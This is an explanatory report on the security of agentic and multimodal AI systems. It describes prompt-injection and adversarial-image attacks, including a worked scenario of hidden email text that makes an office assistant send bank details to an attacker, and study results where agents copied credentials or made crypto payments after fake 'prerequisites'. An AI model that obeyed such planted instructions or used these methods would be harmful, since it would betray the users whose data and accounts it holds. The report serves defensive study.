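# Securing agentic and multimodal AI systems against attacks through prompts, data and training

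## How does an agentic, multimodal system differ from the software that perimeter security was built for?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses a sequence of actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading a file, opening a page or sending a message. Many agents run on multimodal models, which take in images, sound or video as well as text. People connect agents to mailboxes, document stores, code and browsers, and the agents act with the permissions of the people they work for.

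An agent contains ordinary software with ordinary bugs, so part of the work of securing it is familiar. The unfamiliar part is defending against attackers who never break into anything. They write an email, a web page or a document, or plant material where a developer will collect it for training. The system takes in this material through its normal routes, and its behaviour changes. Many of the defences that organisations already have come from perimeter security, which was suited to a particular kind of program. It separates a trusted inside from an untrusted outside and checks what crosses between them.

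### The application behind the firewall

In a web application for expense claims, for example, an employee logs in and fills in a form with a date, an amount and a reason, and the program writes a row to a database. A firewall in front of the company's network lets web traffic through to one server and drops every other connection from outside. Programmers wrote the application's steps in advance, and it follows the same steps for every claim.

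Each of these controls rests on an assumption. The firewall is useful if dangerous traffic differs from harmless traffic in its source or in the service it tries to reach. The login is useful if a request made under an employee's name reflects what that employee wants. Typed inputs (a number in the amount field, a date in the date field) work only if a developer can describe valid input in advance. Fixed code lets a reviewer read the program and list what it can do.

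Database security also assumes that the engine can tell a command from a value, and for years this assumption failed. In SQL injection attacks, people typed fragments of the database's own language into form fields, and carelessly written programs ran them as commands. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare. The fix was the parameterised query, which gives the engine the command and the values separately so that it can never read a value as a command. This was possible because database engines already treated commands and values as different things.

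Security engineers describe such a system with a few terms that also apply to agents. A trust boundary is a point where data or authority passes between parties that deserve different degrees of trust. The expense application has trust boundaries at the firewall, the login page and the call to the database. The attack surface is every point where an attacker can supply input to a system or take something out of it. A threat model is a written account of what needs protection, from whom, and how an attacker could reach it. The expense application's threat model fits on a page. It covers protecting claims and bank details from outsiders and dishonest employees, who might use stolen passwords, malformed input or an unpatched server.

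Perimeter security had problems well before agents arrived. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) gave two reasons in *Zero Trust Architecture*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A company with remote staff and cloud services no longer has a single, identifiable perimeter, and an attacker who gets through a perimeter can then move around inside unhindered. They proposed zero trust instead, which grants no access based on network location and requires authentication and authorisation before each session with a resource.

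Security engineers have already given up the perimeter model, and the zero trust model helps with agents in part because it limits what any account can reach. But its checks still mostly concern who is asking and from what device. An agent that reads a stranger's email and then opens a confidential file presents valid credentials both times. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) argues that roles and API keys similarly establish identity but give little insight into how sensitive the data is, why someone wants it, or who receives it afterwards.

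### One request through an agent

The example from here on is an AI office assistant that reads its user's mail, shared files and screenshots, keeps notes from one session to the next, opens web pages and sends messages. Suppose its user, a purchasing manager, asks it to find a supplier's latest quote and tell the finance team the total.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent Codex handles a request, and an office assistant can work the same way. The program around the model first assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, some facts about the environment and the user's own words. In Codex, each item of input has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicates how much weight it should have. The software then converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers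 that stand for pieces of text. The context window is the single sequence of tokens, from all sources, that the model reads before it produces its next output. Engineers, including Bolin, also use the term for the maximum length of that sequence.

The model reads this sequence and generates either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here it requests a mail search for the supplier's name. The model cannot access the mailbox itself, so the surrounding program runs the search with the manager's credentials, appends the supplier's email to the prompt and runs the model again on the whole sequence. The email refers to a price list in an attached screenshot. The model requests the attachment, and the program adds the image to the same sequence. After another round the model has a total, and after one more it calls the messaging tool. The loop stops when the model writes a message to its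 user instead of requesting a tool call.

A single request to Codex can lead to hundreds of tool calls, according to Bolin, and each new prompt begins with the entire previous one. Text that enters in an early round therefore stays in the model's input in later rounds, until the sequence grows too long and Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

Nothing in this story would have triggered the company's defences. The supplier's email came in through the mail server, like any other, and the manager was entitled to read it. The expense application would have stored a stranger's words as a value in a database column, whereas the assistant combined them with the developer's instructions and the manager's request in the single input that the model uses to choose its next action. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, describes this in terms of the control plane, the part of a system that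 decides what the other parts do. In an agent, the model is the control plane, and its decisions depend on what it reads. A malicious document can therefore redirect the agent's tool calls "without touching a single authentication boundary".

The roles that Codex attaches to its inputs steer the model toward the developer's words, but nothing outside the model forces it to follow them, so the roles do not restore the missing boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, calls this kind of protection probabilistic at best.

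*SoK*, a review of the attack surface of agents (Dehghantanha, 2026), places one critical trust boundary where outside content enters the model's context and another where the model's output reaches something that can execute it. Neither has to be at the edge of a network, so the threat model changes too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* assumes an attacker who controls or influences some web pages, documents or tool outputs that the agent will come across. This attacker needs neither access to the model's internals nor an earlier break-in.

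The company that builds an agent often does not run all of its tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data run by others. According to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, created it in 2024. The MCP specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them based on its own reading of the context. The standard has spread quickly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of its development kits, four times the level at the start of the year, and more than 950 servers in Claude's directory. These are the company's figures, and downloads are a loose measure of use.

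MCP tunnels, a feature in the same announcement that is still a research preview, connect Claude to servers inside a private network without a public endpoint or an inbound firewall rule. The firewall still stops strangers on the internet from opening a connection to the internal server, but a model that has just read a stranger's web page may be able to call that server's tools. The July revision of MCP also tightened authorisation, which controls who may connect but not what the model has read before it makes the call.

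### Seven design dimensions

Some systems built on a language model carry only part of this exposure. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, reviewed 128 papers and derived seven dimensions of agent design, each a scale from less to more flexible. A plain chatbot, which takes text from its user, returns text and remembers nothing, is at the lowest level of every scale. The last column of the table applies the scales to the office assistant.

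| Dimension | Level 1 (plain chatbot) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input trust: which outside data the agent relies on | None | Predefined sources | Arbitrary sources | Level 3: anyone can send it mail, and it opens web pages |
| Access sensitivity: which private data it can reach | None | Predefined data | Arbitrary data | Level 3: whatever the mailbox and shared files happen to hold |
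| Workflow: who sets the order of steps | Simple chat, no further steps | The developer, in advance | The model, as it goes | Level 3 |
| Action: what it can do | Answer | Answer and retrieve | Answer, retrieve and execute | Level 3: it sends messages |
| Memory: what it retains | Nothing | The current session | Notes across sessions | Level 3 |
| Tool: which tools it can call | None | Known tools | Arbitrary tools | Level 2, or 3 if its user may add any MCP server |
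| User interface: how user and agent interact | Text only | Image previews | Interactive web elements | Level 2, if it shows images and previews beside its text |

Kim and colleagues group the dimensions by their effect on risk. The input trust, memory and tool dimensions widen the attack surface. Workflow gives an attacker more opportunities to redirect the model, because the model chooses its own steps. Access sensitivity, action and user interface determine how bad the consequences are. At run time, the plain chatbot only answers what the user types, so a user who subverts it gets a bad answer on their own screen. In the office assistant, hostile text usually harms someone other than the person who wrote it, and the victim may never see the text.

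The survey's argument for this link between flexibility and risk is based on how agents are structured and on known attacks. It does not compare attack rates across levels, so the table can guide where to look but does not show how likely an attack is. The seven dimensions also do not include the type of input. Screenshots and plain text both fall under input trust, although an image can carry content that a text filter does not detect.

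The levels are design choices, so a developer can lower one of them. An assistant that couldn't send or change anything would drop to level 2 for action. The purchasing manager would then have to write to the finance team personally, which is the work the assistant was meant to save.

### Three classes of weakness

The first class is prompt interpretation, in which a model may follow text or an image as an instruction when it should only process it as data. This is the basis of prompt injection, and it breaks the assumption behind typed inputs and databases that a system can tell commands from values. A date field rejects anything that is not a date, but no developer can specify a format that only harmless emails match. *When Agents Handle Secrets* locates the attack surface in the meaning of the data, which checks on origin and format do not examine.

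Agents also handle data differently. They copy private data into contexts, notes and outgoing calls, and they store outside material where they will later read it back. This undermines the assumptions behind firewalls and logins, because material on the inside may have come from a stranger, and a request under a valid name may not be what that person wanted. The internal layout of many agents makes the problem worse. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) examines agents in the style of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and finds that in many of them the model, tools, memory and file access share one trust domain. An operating system keeps comparable parts separate and checks the traffic between them.

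The third class is training. Anyone who can plant material in a model's training data, or tamper with the model itself, can shape its behaviour before any user has installed it. The assumption that a reviewer can read the program also fails, because a model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights that nobody can inspect line by line as they would source code.

Researchers disagree about whether such a component belongs in the trusted computing base, the set of components whose compromise undermines the security of the whole system. Dehghantanha includes the model's weights. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* puts the model outside the base and calls for guarantees that hold even if someone has hidden a backdoor in the weights. The two positions are closer in practice than they sound, since Dehghantanha also wants everything the model produces checked before it runs. Leaving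 the model outside the base is still the safer starting point for a buyer, who can seldom find out what went into the training data.

The classes overlap in actual attacks. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that probe computer systems for security holes, draws separate boundaries around the model, its context and execution. It assigns poisoned memories and documents to the context boundary, alongside prompt injection. An attack can thus begin as a storage problem and become an interpretation problem when the agent reads the stored text.

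### Which old controls still work

Most of the older controls still do the job they were designed for. Logins stop people without an account, and firewalls stop unwanted connections. Patching and input checks matter as much as before because an agent's tools are conventional programs. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws that could let an attacker run their own code, across 11 agent frameworks. Logs also remain useful. David C recommends recording tool calls, and possibly the model's full input and output, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed calls may expose them.

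Older security methods are most promising at the tool call. The model reads free text, but its requests are structured, each with a tool name and a set of arguments. A conventional program can inspect a request before it is carried out and block, for example, a message to an address outside the company. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* draws on long-established principles here, including complete mediation, which means that every request passes such a check. Agents can fall short of this in practice. For instance, the sandbox around Codex's own command-line tool does not cover tools provided through MCP, which Bolin says must enforce their own limits.

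The other principle is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its current task needs. This is harder with an agent than with an ordinary program. The developer of an Android app knows what the app is for and can declare its permissions once, at installation. An agent has no fixed purpose. The office assistant needs to read one supplier's mail and write to one team to pass on the supplier's quote, but an hour later the manager may ask for something that involves neither. Standing permissions that cover every request are much broader than any single request needs, and an attacker who misleads the assistant can use all of them. The alternative is to work out the permissions from each plain-language request, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists doing this reliably as an unsolved research problem.

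## Why can text that an agent merely reads take control of it?

A language model has no internal mechanism that separates the text it should obey from the text it should only read. Developers train models to follow only the user's instructions, and the models usually do, but anyone who can get text into an agent's input still has some chance of directing it. This makes broad permissions more dangerous.

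### How a model chooses its next action

At each step, a language model estimates how likely every token in its vocabulary is to come next, given the whole sequence so far:

P(next token | all tokens so far)

The surrounding software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A tool call is a series of tokens that the model generates this way.

In the office assistant, "all tokens so far" includes the developer's instructions, the manager's request and the supplier's email. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and its layers combine these numbers across the sequence, so an early word can affect how the model processes every later one. This lets the model connect "the total" in the manager's request with a figure in the email, but it also means a sentence in the email can raise the probability of a particular tool call. David C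 writes that a model makes no distinction between data and instructions, and that "there is only ever 'next token'".

The markers that show who wrote each message are tokens too. Software can stop outsiders from inserting genuine markers, but it cannot control how the model responds to the words that follow one. The markers work because developers trained the model on examples in which it obeyed the developer and the user and ignored commands in tool results. This training creates a strong tendency, but an unusual or persuasive passage can still overcome it. Hardware can do better by enforcing labels, as in David C's example of ARM processors that tag memory by its purpose.

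### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

A parameterised query prevents SQL injection because the database engine fixes the structure of a command before it fills in the values. A developer can write a prompt that looks similar, with a labelled space for the supplier's email and a warning to treat the contents as data. But the model's actions depend on the whole input, including the email, and no earlier stage fixes what it will do.

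Instructions and data are also hard to separate because users sometimes want an agent to follow instructions in the text it reads. A manager may want the assistant to follow the ordering instructions in a supplier's document, and a programmer may want a coding agent to follow the setup steps in a project's README file. The same sentence can be useful guidance or an attack, depending on who wrote it and what the user wants. Database values don't raise this problem, because no application needs to carry out instructions in a name field.

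David C lists several partial remedies, including detectors, training that gives priority to instructions, and marks that highlight data. He argues that all of them try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks they can only reduce the risk and the damage with a language model. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

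His argument is about how current models work, and it does not rule out building a different kind. He writes only that prompt injection "may never" be fully mitigated. But his warning does not depend on full mitigation being impossible. Websites adopted SQL widely before developers had dealt with SQL injection, and a decade of breaches followed. He fears the same will happen as companies build generative AI into most of their applications.

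### Who attacks whom

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, when the standard example was a user typing commands into a simple text application. In this form, called direct prompt injection, someone types instructions to the system to override its developer's instructions. For example, an employee attacks the developer by typing a message to make the office assistant reveal the developer's confidential instructions.

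In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads while working for someone else, so the user is a victim. David C gives the example of a job applicant who puts hidden text in a CV so that a recruiter's AI system will approve it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) described this type of attack and demonstrated data theft and other attacks against systems then in use. Those systems are now out of date, but this type of attack still worked in 2025. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarised a series in which the researcher Johann Rehberger published a report a day on vulnerable AI tools, including ChatGPT, Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot.

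A jailbreak is an input a user gives a model to make it produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as working malware. It targets the model's training, whereas a direct injection targets the instructions of one application. A single message can do both, and many writers merge the terms. OODA Loop's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*, for example, defines direct injection as a jailbreak. The distinction matters to a defender mainly because a provider can ban a user who keeps trying jailbreaks, but the account in an indirect injection belongs to the person under attack.

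### An indirect injection in the office assistant

Suppose an attacker knows that the purchasing manager's company buys from a certain supplier. The attacker sends an email that mentions the supplier and contains a plausible quote. Below the figures, the attacker claims, in white text on a white background, that the finance team requires a check before anyone reports a total, which consists of sending the company's list of supplier bank details to an outside address.

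The email sits in the mailbox until the manager asks for the latest quote and the assistant's search brings the email into the context window. The manager would see blank space below the figures, but the program around the model extracts the text without its colours, so the model receives the hidden paragraph in the same form as the rest of the email. If the attack works, the model requests a file search, and the program runs it with the manager's credentials. The model then calls the messaging tool to send the list to the attacker. Finally, it sends the correct total to the finance team, and the manager sees that the task is finished.

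The attack can fail if the search returns a different email, the model detects the trick, or a conventional control blocks the outside address.

The hostile paragraph in this example presents the theft as a step needed to complete the manager's task. Developers train models to favour the user when an instruction openly contradicts what the user wants, but a false prerequisite creates no obvious conflict. It also resembles real requirements that agents encounter in legitimate work. For example, a program may not start until someone installs a missing component, and the error message often names the component. An agent that disregarded every instruction of this kind would be safer but would fail at many ordinary tasks.

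### How text gets in unseen

A person sees a web page as the browser displays it, while an agent may receive the page's source or text extracted from it. Website authors can therefore hide text from people by styling it to be tiny or transparent, for example, or by putting it in comments that browsers don't display or in metadata, which describes the page to search engines and other software. They can hide text in documents and emails in similar ways, and images and sound can also carry instructions.

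Some content arrives without any action by the user. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* includes a calendar invitation with hostile instructions in the meeting agenda. The mail program adds the meeting to the victim's calendar before the victim accepts it, so an assistant that summarises the calendar will read the agenda.

Coding agents also read material that few people think of as messages. When an agent lists a folder, the file names enter its context even if it never opens the files. Agents consult configuration files, which most software projects include, to find out how to build or run a program. Terminal output, the text that a program prints as it runs, can include an error message from an online service that a stranger controls. An archive can bring in many files at once. Agents often need this material to do their work, so developers cannot simply leave it out.

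### INFUSE: injections in long tasks

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested attacks through these routes. They built 40 tasks for command-line agents, including debugging, managing files and deploying software. They also wrote 56 attacks with five kinds of goal: stealing data, altering data, gaining privileges, disabling safeguards and introducing untrustworthy software. Their system planted the hostile text in one or more of five locations: file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. The agent then carried out the user's task in an isolated container, where it could do no real harm.

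The researchers scored each run in two ways. A language model judged from the run's record whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions or decisions, and automated checks looked for concrete evidence, such as a stolen file or a changed credential. Across 26,220 attacks on 19 models without added defences, the average attack success rate was 19.6% according to the language model judge and 15.4% according to the checks.

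Those averages combine older and newer models. The mean of the judge's rates, calculated from the published figures, is about 24% for the seven models released before 2025 and 17% for the twelve released since. The rates also vary widely among the newer models.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, by the judge | Attacks that succeeded, by automated checks | User's task completed despite the attack, by the judge |
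|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9% | 36.2% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 94.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.2% | 18.5% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 52.6% |

GPT-5 was often compromised, though it completed the largest share of tasks of any model in the study. Nguyen and colleagues concluded from its records that it often mistook injected instructions for legitimate prerequisites and carried them out alongside the requested work. In a run with GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, the user asked the agent to remove weak cryptography from a project. The first command returned a fake notice that a security audit had to come first. The agent read a file of cloud credentials, copied them into a file in the project and went back to the cryptography. Such cases show how presenting an instruction as a prerequisite can work, but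 the study did not compare the same attacks with and without that framing.

Attacks succeeded in 51.6% of runs on a technical writing task and 49.9% on a file organisation task, but in only 4.6% on an image processing task. The researchers closely examined five tasks with high success rates, and in all five the user's request directed the agent to read material in its environment. This is consistent with agents being more exposed when they read more, although the researchers had no matched group of safer tasks for comparison.

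INFUSE records which of five locations each payload arrived through, but reports attack success by model, task, type of harm and defence, not by location. It therefore shows that agents follow text from such locations, but not whether a file name is more or less dangerous than a terminal message.

A smaller experiment tested whether labels can supply the missing boundary. On a set of especially successful attacks, the average success rate was 58.2% without a defence. Wrapping everything the agent read in labels that marked its origin, with a reminder not to obey untrusted data, lowered the rate to 25.7%. Repeated instructions to follow only the user's original task lowered it to 14.3%. Both methods add more text to the same sequence, and although they can make the agent much less likely to obey an attacker, some attacks still succeed.

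The exact rates are uncertain. In a sample that people also labelled, the judge missed 24 of 60 compromises, so it may undercount them. But it also counts agents that begin to follow an injection without achieving the attacker's goal. The researchers wrote the attacks by hand and did not tune them to each model, though a determined attacker could.

The software around the model also affects whether an attack works. The main results come from Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple program that lets a model issue one command at a time. When the researchers repeated 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex, only 22.4% worked again. Some of that drop may be due to chance, because they repeated only attacks that had already succeeded once.

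### Payloads on the open web

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, April 2026) describes hostile text that the security company Forcepoint found on live websites.

| Location of the text | Payloads | What an obedient agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| Comments in the page's source | 4 | Send the attacker a secret key, open an administration page, pay $5,000 through PayPal, or refuse to process the page |
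| Text hidden by the page's styling | 3 | Refuse questions about the page, send readers to the site, or promote its author's consulting work |
| Text hidden with accessibility features | 1 | Change its output, possibly as a test of which systems obey |
| Page metadata | 1 | Direct money to a donation link |
| Visible text | 1 | Delete files, apparently backups |

Sewani writes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but he identifies no agent that obeyed and no victim who lost anything. Some of the payloads look more like self-promotion than crime: two pages were apparently written to get AI systems to send readers or clients to whoever wrote them.

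Google's researchers reached a similar view from a much larger search, in which they scanned Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for known injection patterns. Google said many of the early matches were harmless, because research papers and security articles quote the phrases attackers use. It found that most of the injections came from individual site authors who seemed to be running "experiments or pranks", as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. One injection was meant to delete a user's files, but Google judged it unlikely to succeed.

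Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google saw a 32% increase in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026. A relative increase is not enough to tell how many such pages exist. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint found similar wording on several sites, which Sewani takes as a sign of organised tools.

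A payload on a website shows only that someone has tried an attack. To find out whether it works, a researcher has to run an agent against it. Gibney did this in a laboratory in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, using a single email summariser with no defences. The test shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed against products in use.

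The security company Zscaler tested a wider range of models with a payload it had found on a website for programmers. The site offered a software library and demanded a small licence fee. Hidden text on the page gave AI agents step-by-step instructions for paying in cryptocurrency, another use of the false prerequisite. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that Zscaler gave a test agent a browser and a payment tool and ran it with 26 models. Four made the payment: two Llama models from 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

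Zscaler also examined the attacker's wallet. It had received some payments, but none for the amount the website requested. The attacker was real and the payload worked on models in a test, but there is no confirmed theft from an agent's user.

### Tools for sale

Criminals are preparing for more of these attacks. In late July 2026, Proofpoint described tools advertised on underground forums that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month. Proofpoint saw the advertisements and sample output, and considers the tools experimental. It doubts, for example, that an agent would process the text in one of the PDFs as intended.

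The security company Bitsight studied 16 of the forums from February to August 2026 and found that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP rose by 67%, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026). Jailbreaking remained the largest topic. These counts measure interest, and much of what people discuss or sell on such forums may never work.

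According to Proofpoint, most reports of prompt injection still come from research and speculation. One exception it cites is a scam page whose author hid instructions in it to get past AI systems that review advertisements. Proofpoint speculates that there are few cases because deceiving people still works so well that criminals have little reason to change their methods. It expects more criminals to target AI systems as companies deploy more applications worth attacking.

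## What do images, screens and sound add to the attack surface?

Multimodal agents give attackers routes for indirect prompt injection that text filters do not cover. A text filter can search an email or a web page for suspicious instructions before an agent reads it, but it cannot search a photograph or a recording, where an instruction is only a pattern of pixels or sound until the model processes it. An agent that works from screenshots processes every advertisement and stranger's post on the screen, and an agent that listens processes what anyone in the room says.

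Attackers can write readable words into an image, compute small pixel changes that push the model towards a chosen output, or prepare an image whose message appears only after software resizes it.

### From picture to model input

A multimodal model usually begins with an encoder, a neural network that converts one type of input into lists of numbers representing its content (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*). The model combines these numbers with those from the text, so an instruction in the supplier's screenshot can influence the office assistant much as one in the email can.

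Developers often train the encoder on a large collection of images before they build the rest of the model. Jain and colleagues point out that the encoder then has a weakness that researchers first found in image classifiers, which assign pictures to categories. Pixel changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mistake one object for another. Of the 65 studies that the survey compares in detail, 58 involve images or video and only 9 involve audio, so there is much less evidence about sound.

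### Readable words in a picture

The simplest image attack is to write an instruction in the picture. Multimodal models can read signs, labels and scanned documents, and they can follow what they read.

In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this works on GPT-4-turbo. That model dates from before 2025, so the rates are out of date, but the trade-off they found is still useful. They added text to everyday photographs telling the model to output a fixed phrase instead of a description. When the text was plainly visible in a bright colour, twelve wordings succeeded in 73% to 100% of attempts.

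The researchers then tried to hide the words by placing them in large, even areas of the photograph, such as a pavement, in a colour close to the background. The best version succeeded in 64% of attempts. When they blended each letter into the photograph pixel by pixel, the success rate never rose above 10%, and very small text almost never worked. With the same colour and position, a longer instruction raised the rate from 41% to 64%.

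An attacker who hides text from people thus risks hiding it from the model too. But the experiment was otherwise easy for the attacker. The model received the photograph without a user request, so the hidden instruction had nothing to compete with. The attack also only had to change an answer, not trigger a tool. The researchers did not report testing whether people noticed the text.

Optical character recognition (OCR), software that extracts text from pictures, lets a defender pass such words to an ordinary text filter, but the filter still has to recognise them as an attack. OCR doesn't help against the next kind of image, which contains no words.

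### Small changes computed to force an output

To a computer, an image is a long list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. The attacker searches for a set of small changes to those numbers that makes the model produce a particular text. In mathematical form, the attacker looks for the change d that minimises

L(f(x + d), y), subject to |dᵢ| ≤ e for every pixel value i

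Here x is the original image, f is the model and y is the target text. The bound e limits how much any pixel value can change, which keeps the picture looking much the same. The loss L measures how far the model is from producing the target. For text, L is usually the cross-entropy, the sum of −log P(token) over the target's tokens, where each probability is conditioned on the tokens before it. The loss is close to zero when the model is almost certain to write the target word for word.

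Attackers find d with the gradient of the loss, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would reduce the loss, and by how much. They change every value slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, pull back any that exceed the bound, round them to whole numbers and repeat. Calculating the gradient means working backwards from the output through every layer of the model, so the attacker needs the model's weights. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of their leading models. Without them, an attacker can only send many trial images and study the answers, or compute the change on another model and hope that it also works on the target.

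In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) applied this method to agents that operate a Windows computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Their "malicious image patches" each filled about a seventh of the screen, either as part of the desktop background or as a picture in a social media post. Each patch was meant to make the model write a short program, which the agent's software would run immediately. One program, 33 tokens long, exhausted the computer's memory, and another opened a website of the attacker's choice.

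The researchers kept optimising until the model gave every token of the target a probability above 99%. Such a high threshold is reasonable because, at exactly 99% per token, a model that samples from its probabilities would write all 33 tokens correctly only about 72% of the time.

A patch trained on a single screenshot and a single user request always worked on that pair but never on a different screenshot. Training on twelve screenshots and twelve requests took at least 20,000 steps, instead of a few thousand at most, but the resulting patches worked on new combinations in 75% to 100% of attempts. The models were from the Llama 3.2 Vision family, released in 2024. One patch trained on three of these models worked on each more than 90% of the time, but it failed on a fourth model from the same family that was not used in training.

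Aichberger and colleagues argue that the attack could still matter, because a one-in-a-million success rate would compromise hundreds of systems if hundreds of millions of people used such agents. The argument depends on many of those people running models whose weights the attacker can download.

### AgentHijack: from the model's output to a real effect

Aichberger and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the model's output matched the target program exactly. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked how often such an output then changes anything on the computer.

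They trained patches against five openly available models and put the patches on a software project page and a local copy of a popular Chinese site for programmers. They combined 15 attack goals, such as copying a private key or deleting a folder of notes, with the two pages and four harmless user tasks. This made 120 cases per model and 600 in total, each run once.

The researchers used three measures. T-ASR is the share of cases in which the model's output contains the complete target command. TAPR is the share in which the agent's parser, the program that translates the model's output into actions, recognises the attacker's action. E2E-ASR is the share in which the final state of the computer shows the intended effect, such as a copy of the key in the attacker's folder.

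| Model | Output contains the command (T-ASR) | Parser accepts the action (TAPR) | Effect completed (E2E-ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

T-ASR fell from 84.5% offline, on prepared screenshots, to 47.0% on live web pages for two reasons. The browser's cropping, compression and small shifts in layout disturbed the patch, and the agents often wrote output that the parser could not use. Aguvis-7B produced explanations or broken fragments of commands, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B often clicked in the wrong place.

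The further fall to 20.3% happened after the parser accepted the action. Some agents typed into the wrong window or ran steps in the wrong order, and some commands failed because of restrictions on the computer. Most of these failures look like mistakes that a better agent might avoid, but the study can't confirm this because the smaller of the two Qwen models completed the attack about four times as often as the larger one. The smaller model also accounts for 67 of the 122 completed attacks, so the 20.3% depends heavily on the choice of models.

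In one successful attack, the user had asked for help installing a program. The agent opened a terminal, copied the target file to the attacker's folder and went back to the installation.

The conditions favoured the attacker because each patch was trained on the same model it later attacked, and all four harmless tasks already required the agent to open a terminal. The patches were also sensitive to position. In a separate test, a patch produced the target command in 11 of 12 attempts at its original place on the page and in none of 96 attempts at eight other places. A real attacker would have to predict the layout of the victim's screen as well as the model behind the agent.

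### Do the computed changes work on closed models?

An attacker without access to a model's weights can compute changes to an image that will fool the model by using a surrogate, an open model that processes images in a similar way. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses several open encoders at once. The method changes a source picture until the encoders represent it much like a chosen target picture. Changes that fool several encoders are more likely to exploit something the closed model's encoder shares with them. The method also varies the picture's brightness and colour while computing the changes, so that the result depends less on any one encoder's details.

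These attacks can work on recent products. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered photograph of a panda as a dog, and an altered pizza as elephants. The researchers uploaded the pictures through the products' ordinary browser pages. These are selected examples, but *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% and 76.5% on two recent Claude versions. However, *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that direct transfer worked less well on commercial models than on open ones, which it attributes to commercial models differing more from the surrogate models used to create the attacks.

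All of these attacks change what the model reports seeing. A malicious image patch is harder to make work, because it must make the model write an exact command in a format that the agent's software accepts. One wrong token can ruin a command, whereas many different sentences can describe a dog. The high rates for false descriptions therefore do not show that an attacker can send commands to a closed model this way, and the malicious image patches failed even on a close relative of the models they were trained on. A false description could still do harm if an agent acts on it, for example after misreading a figure on an invoice.

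### Text that appears after resizing

Many AI products shrink large images before passing them to the model. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (August 2025) showed that this step can turn a harmless-looking picture into one with a readable instruction.

When software shrinks a picture, it calculates each new pixel from several old ones:

new pixel = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

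Bicubic interpolation, a common method, computes each new pixel from 16 old pixels, some with much larger weights w than others. Many different large pictures therefore shrink to nearly the same small one, so an attacker can choose a large picture that looks innocent but shrinks to one containing words. The attacker needs to know the resizing method but not the model's weights, so the attack can work on a closed model. Trail of Bits identified the method each product used by submitting test patterns and examining how the product distorted them.

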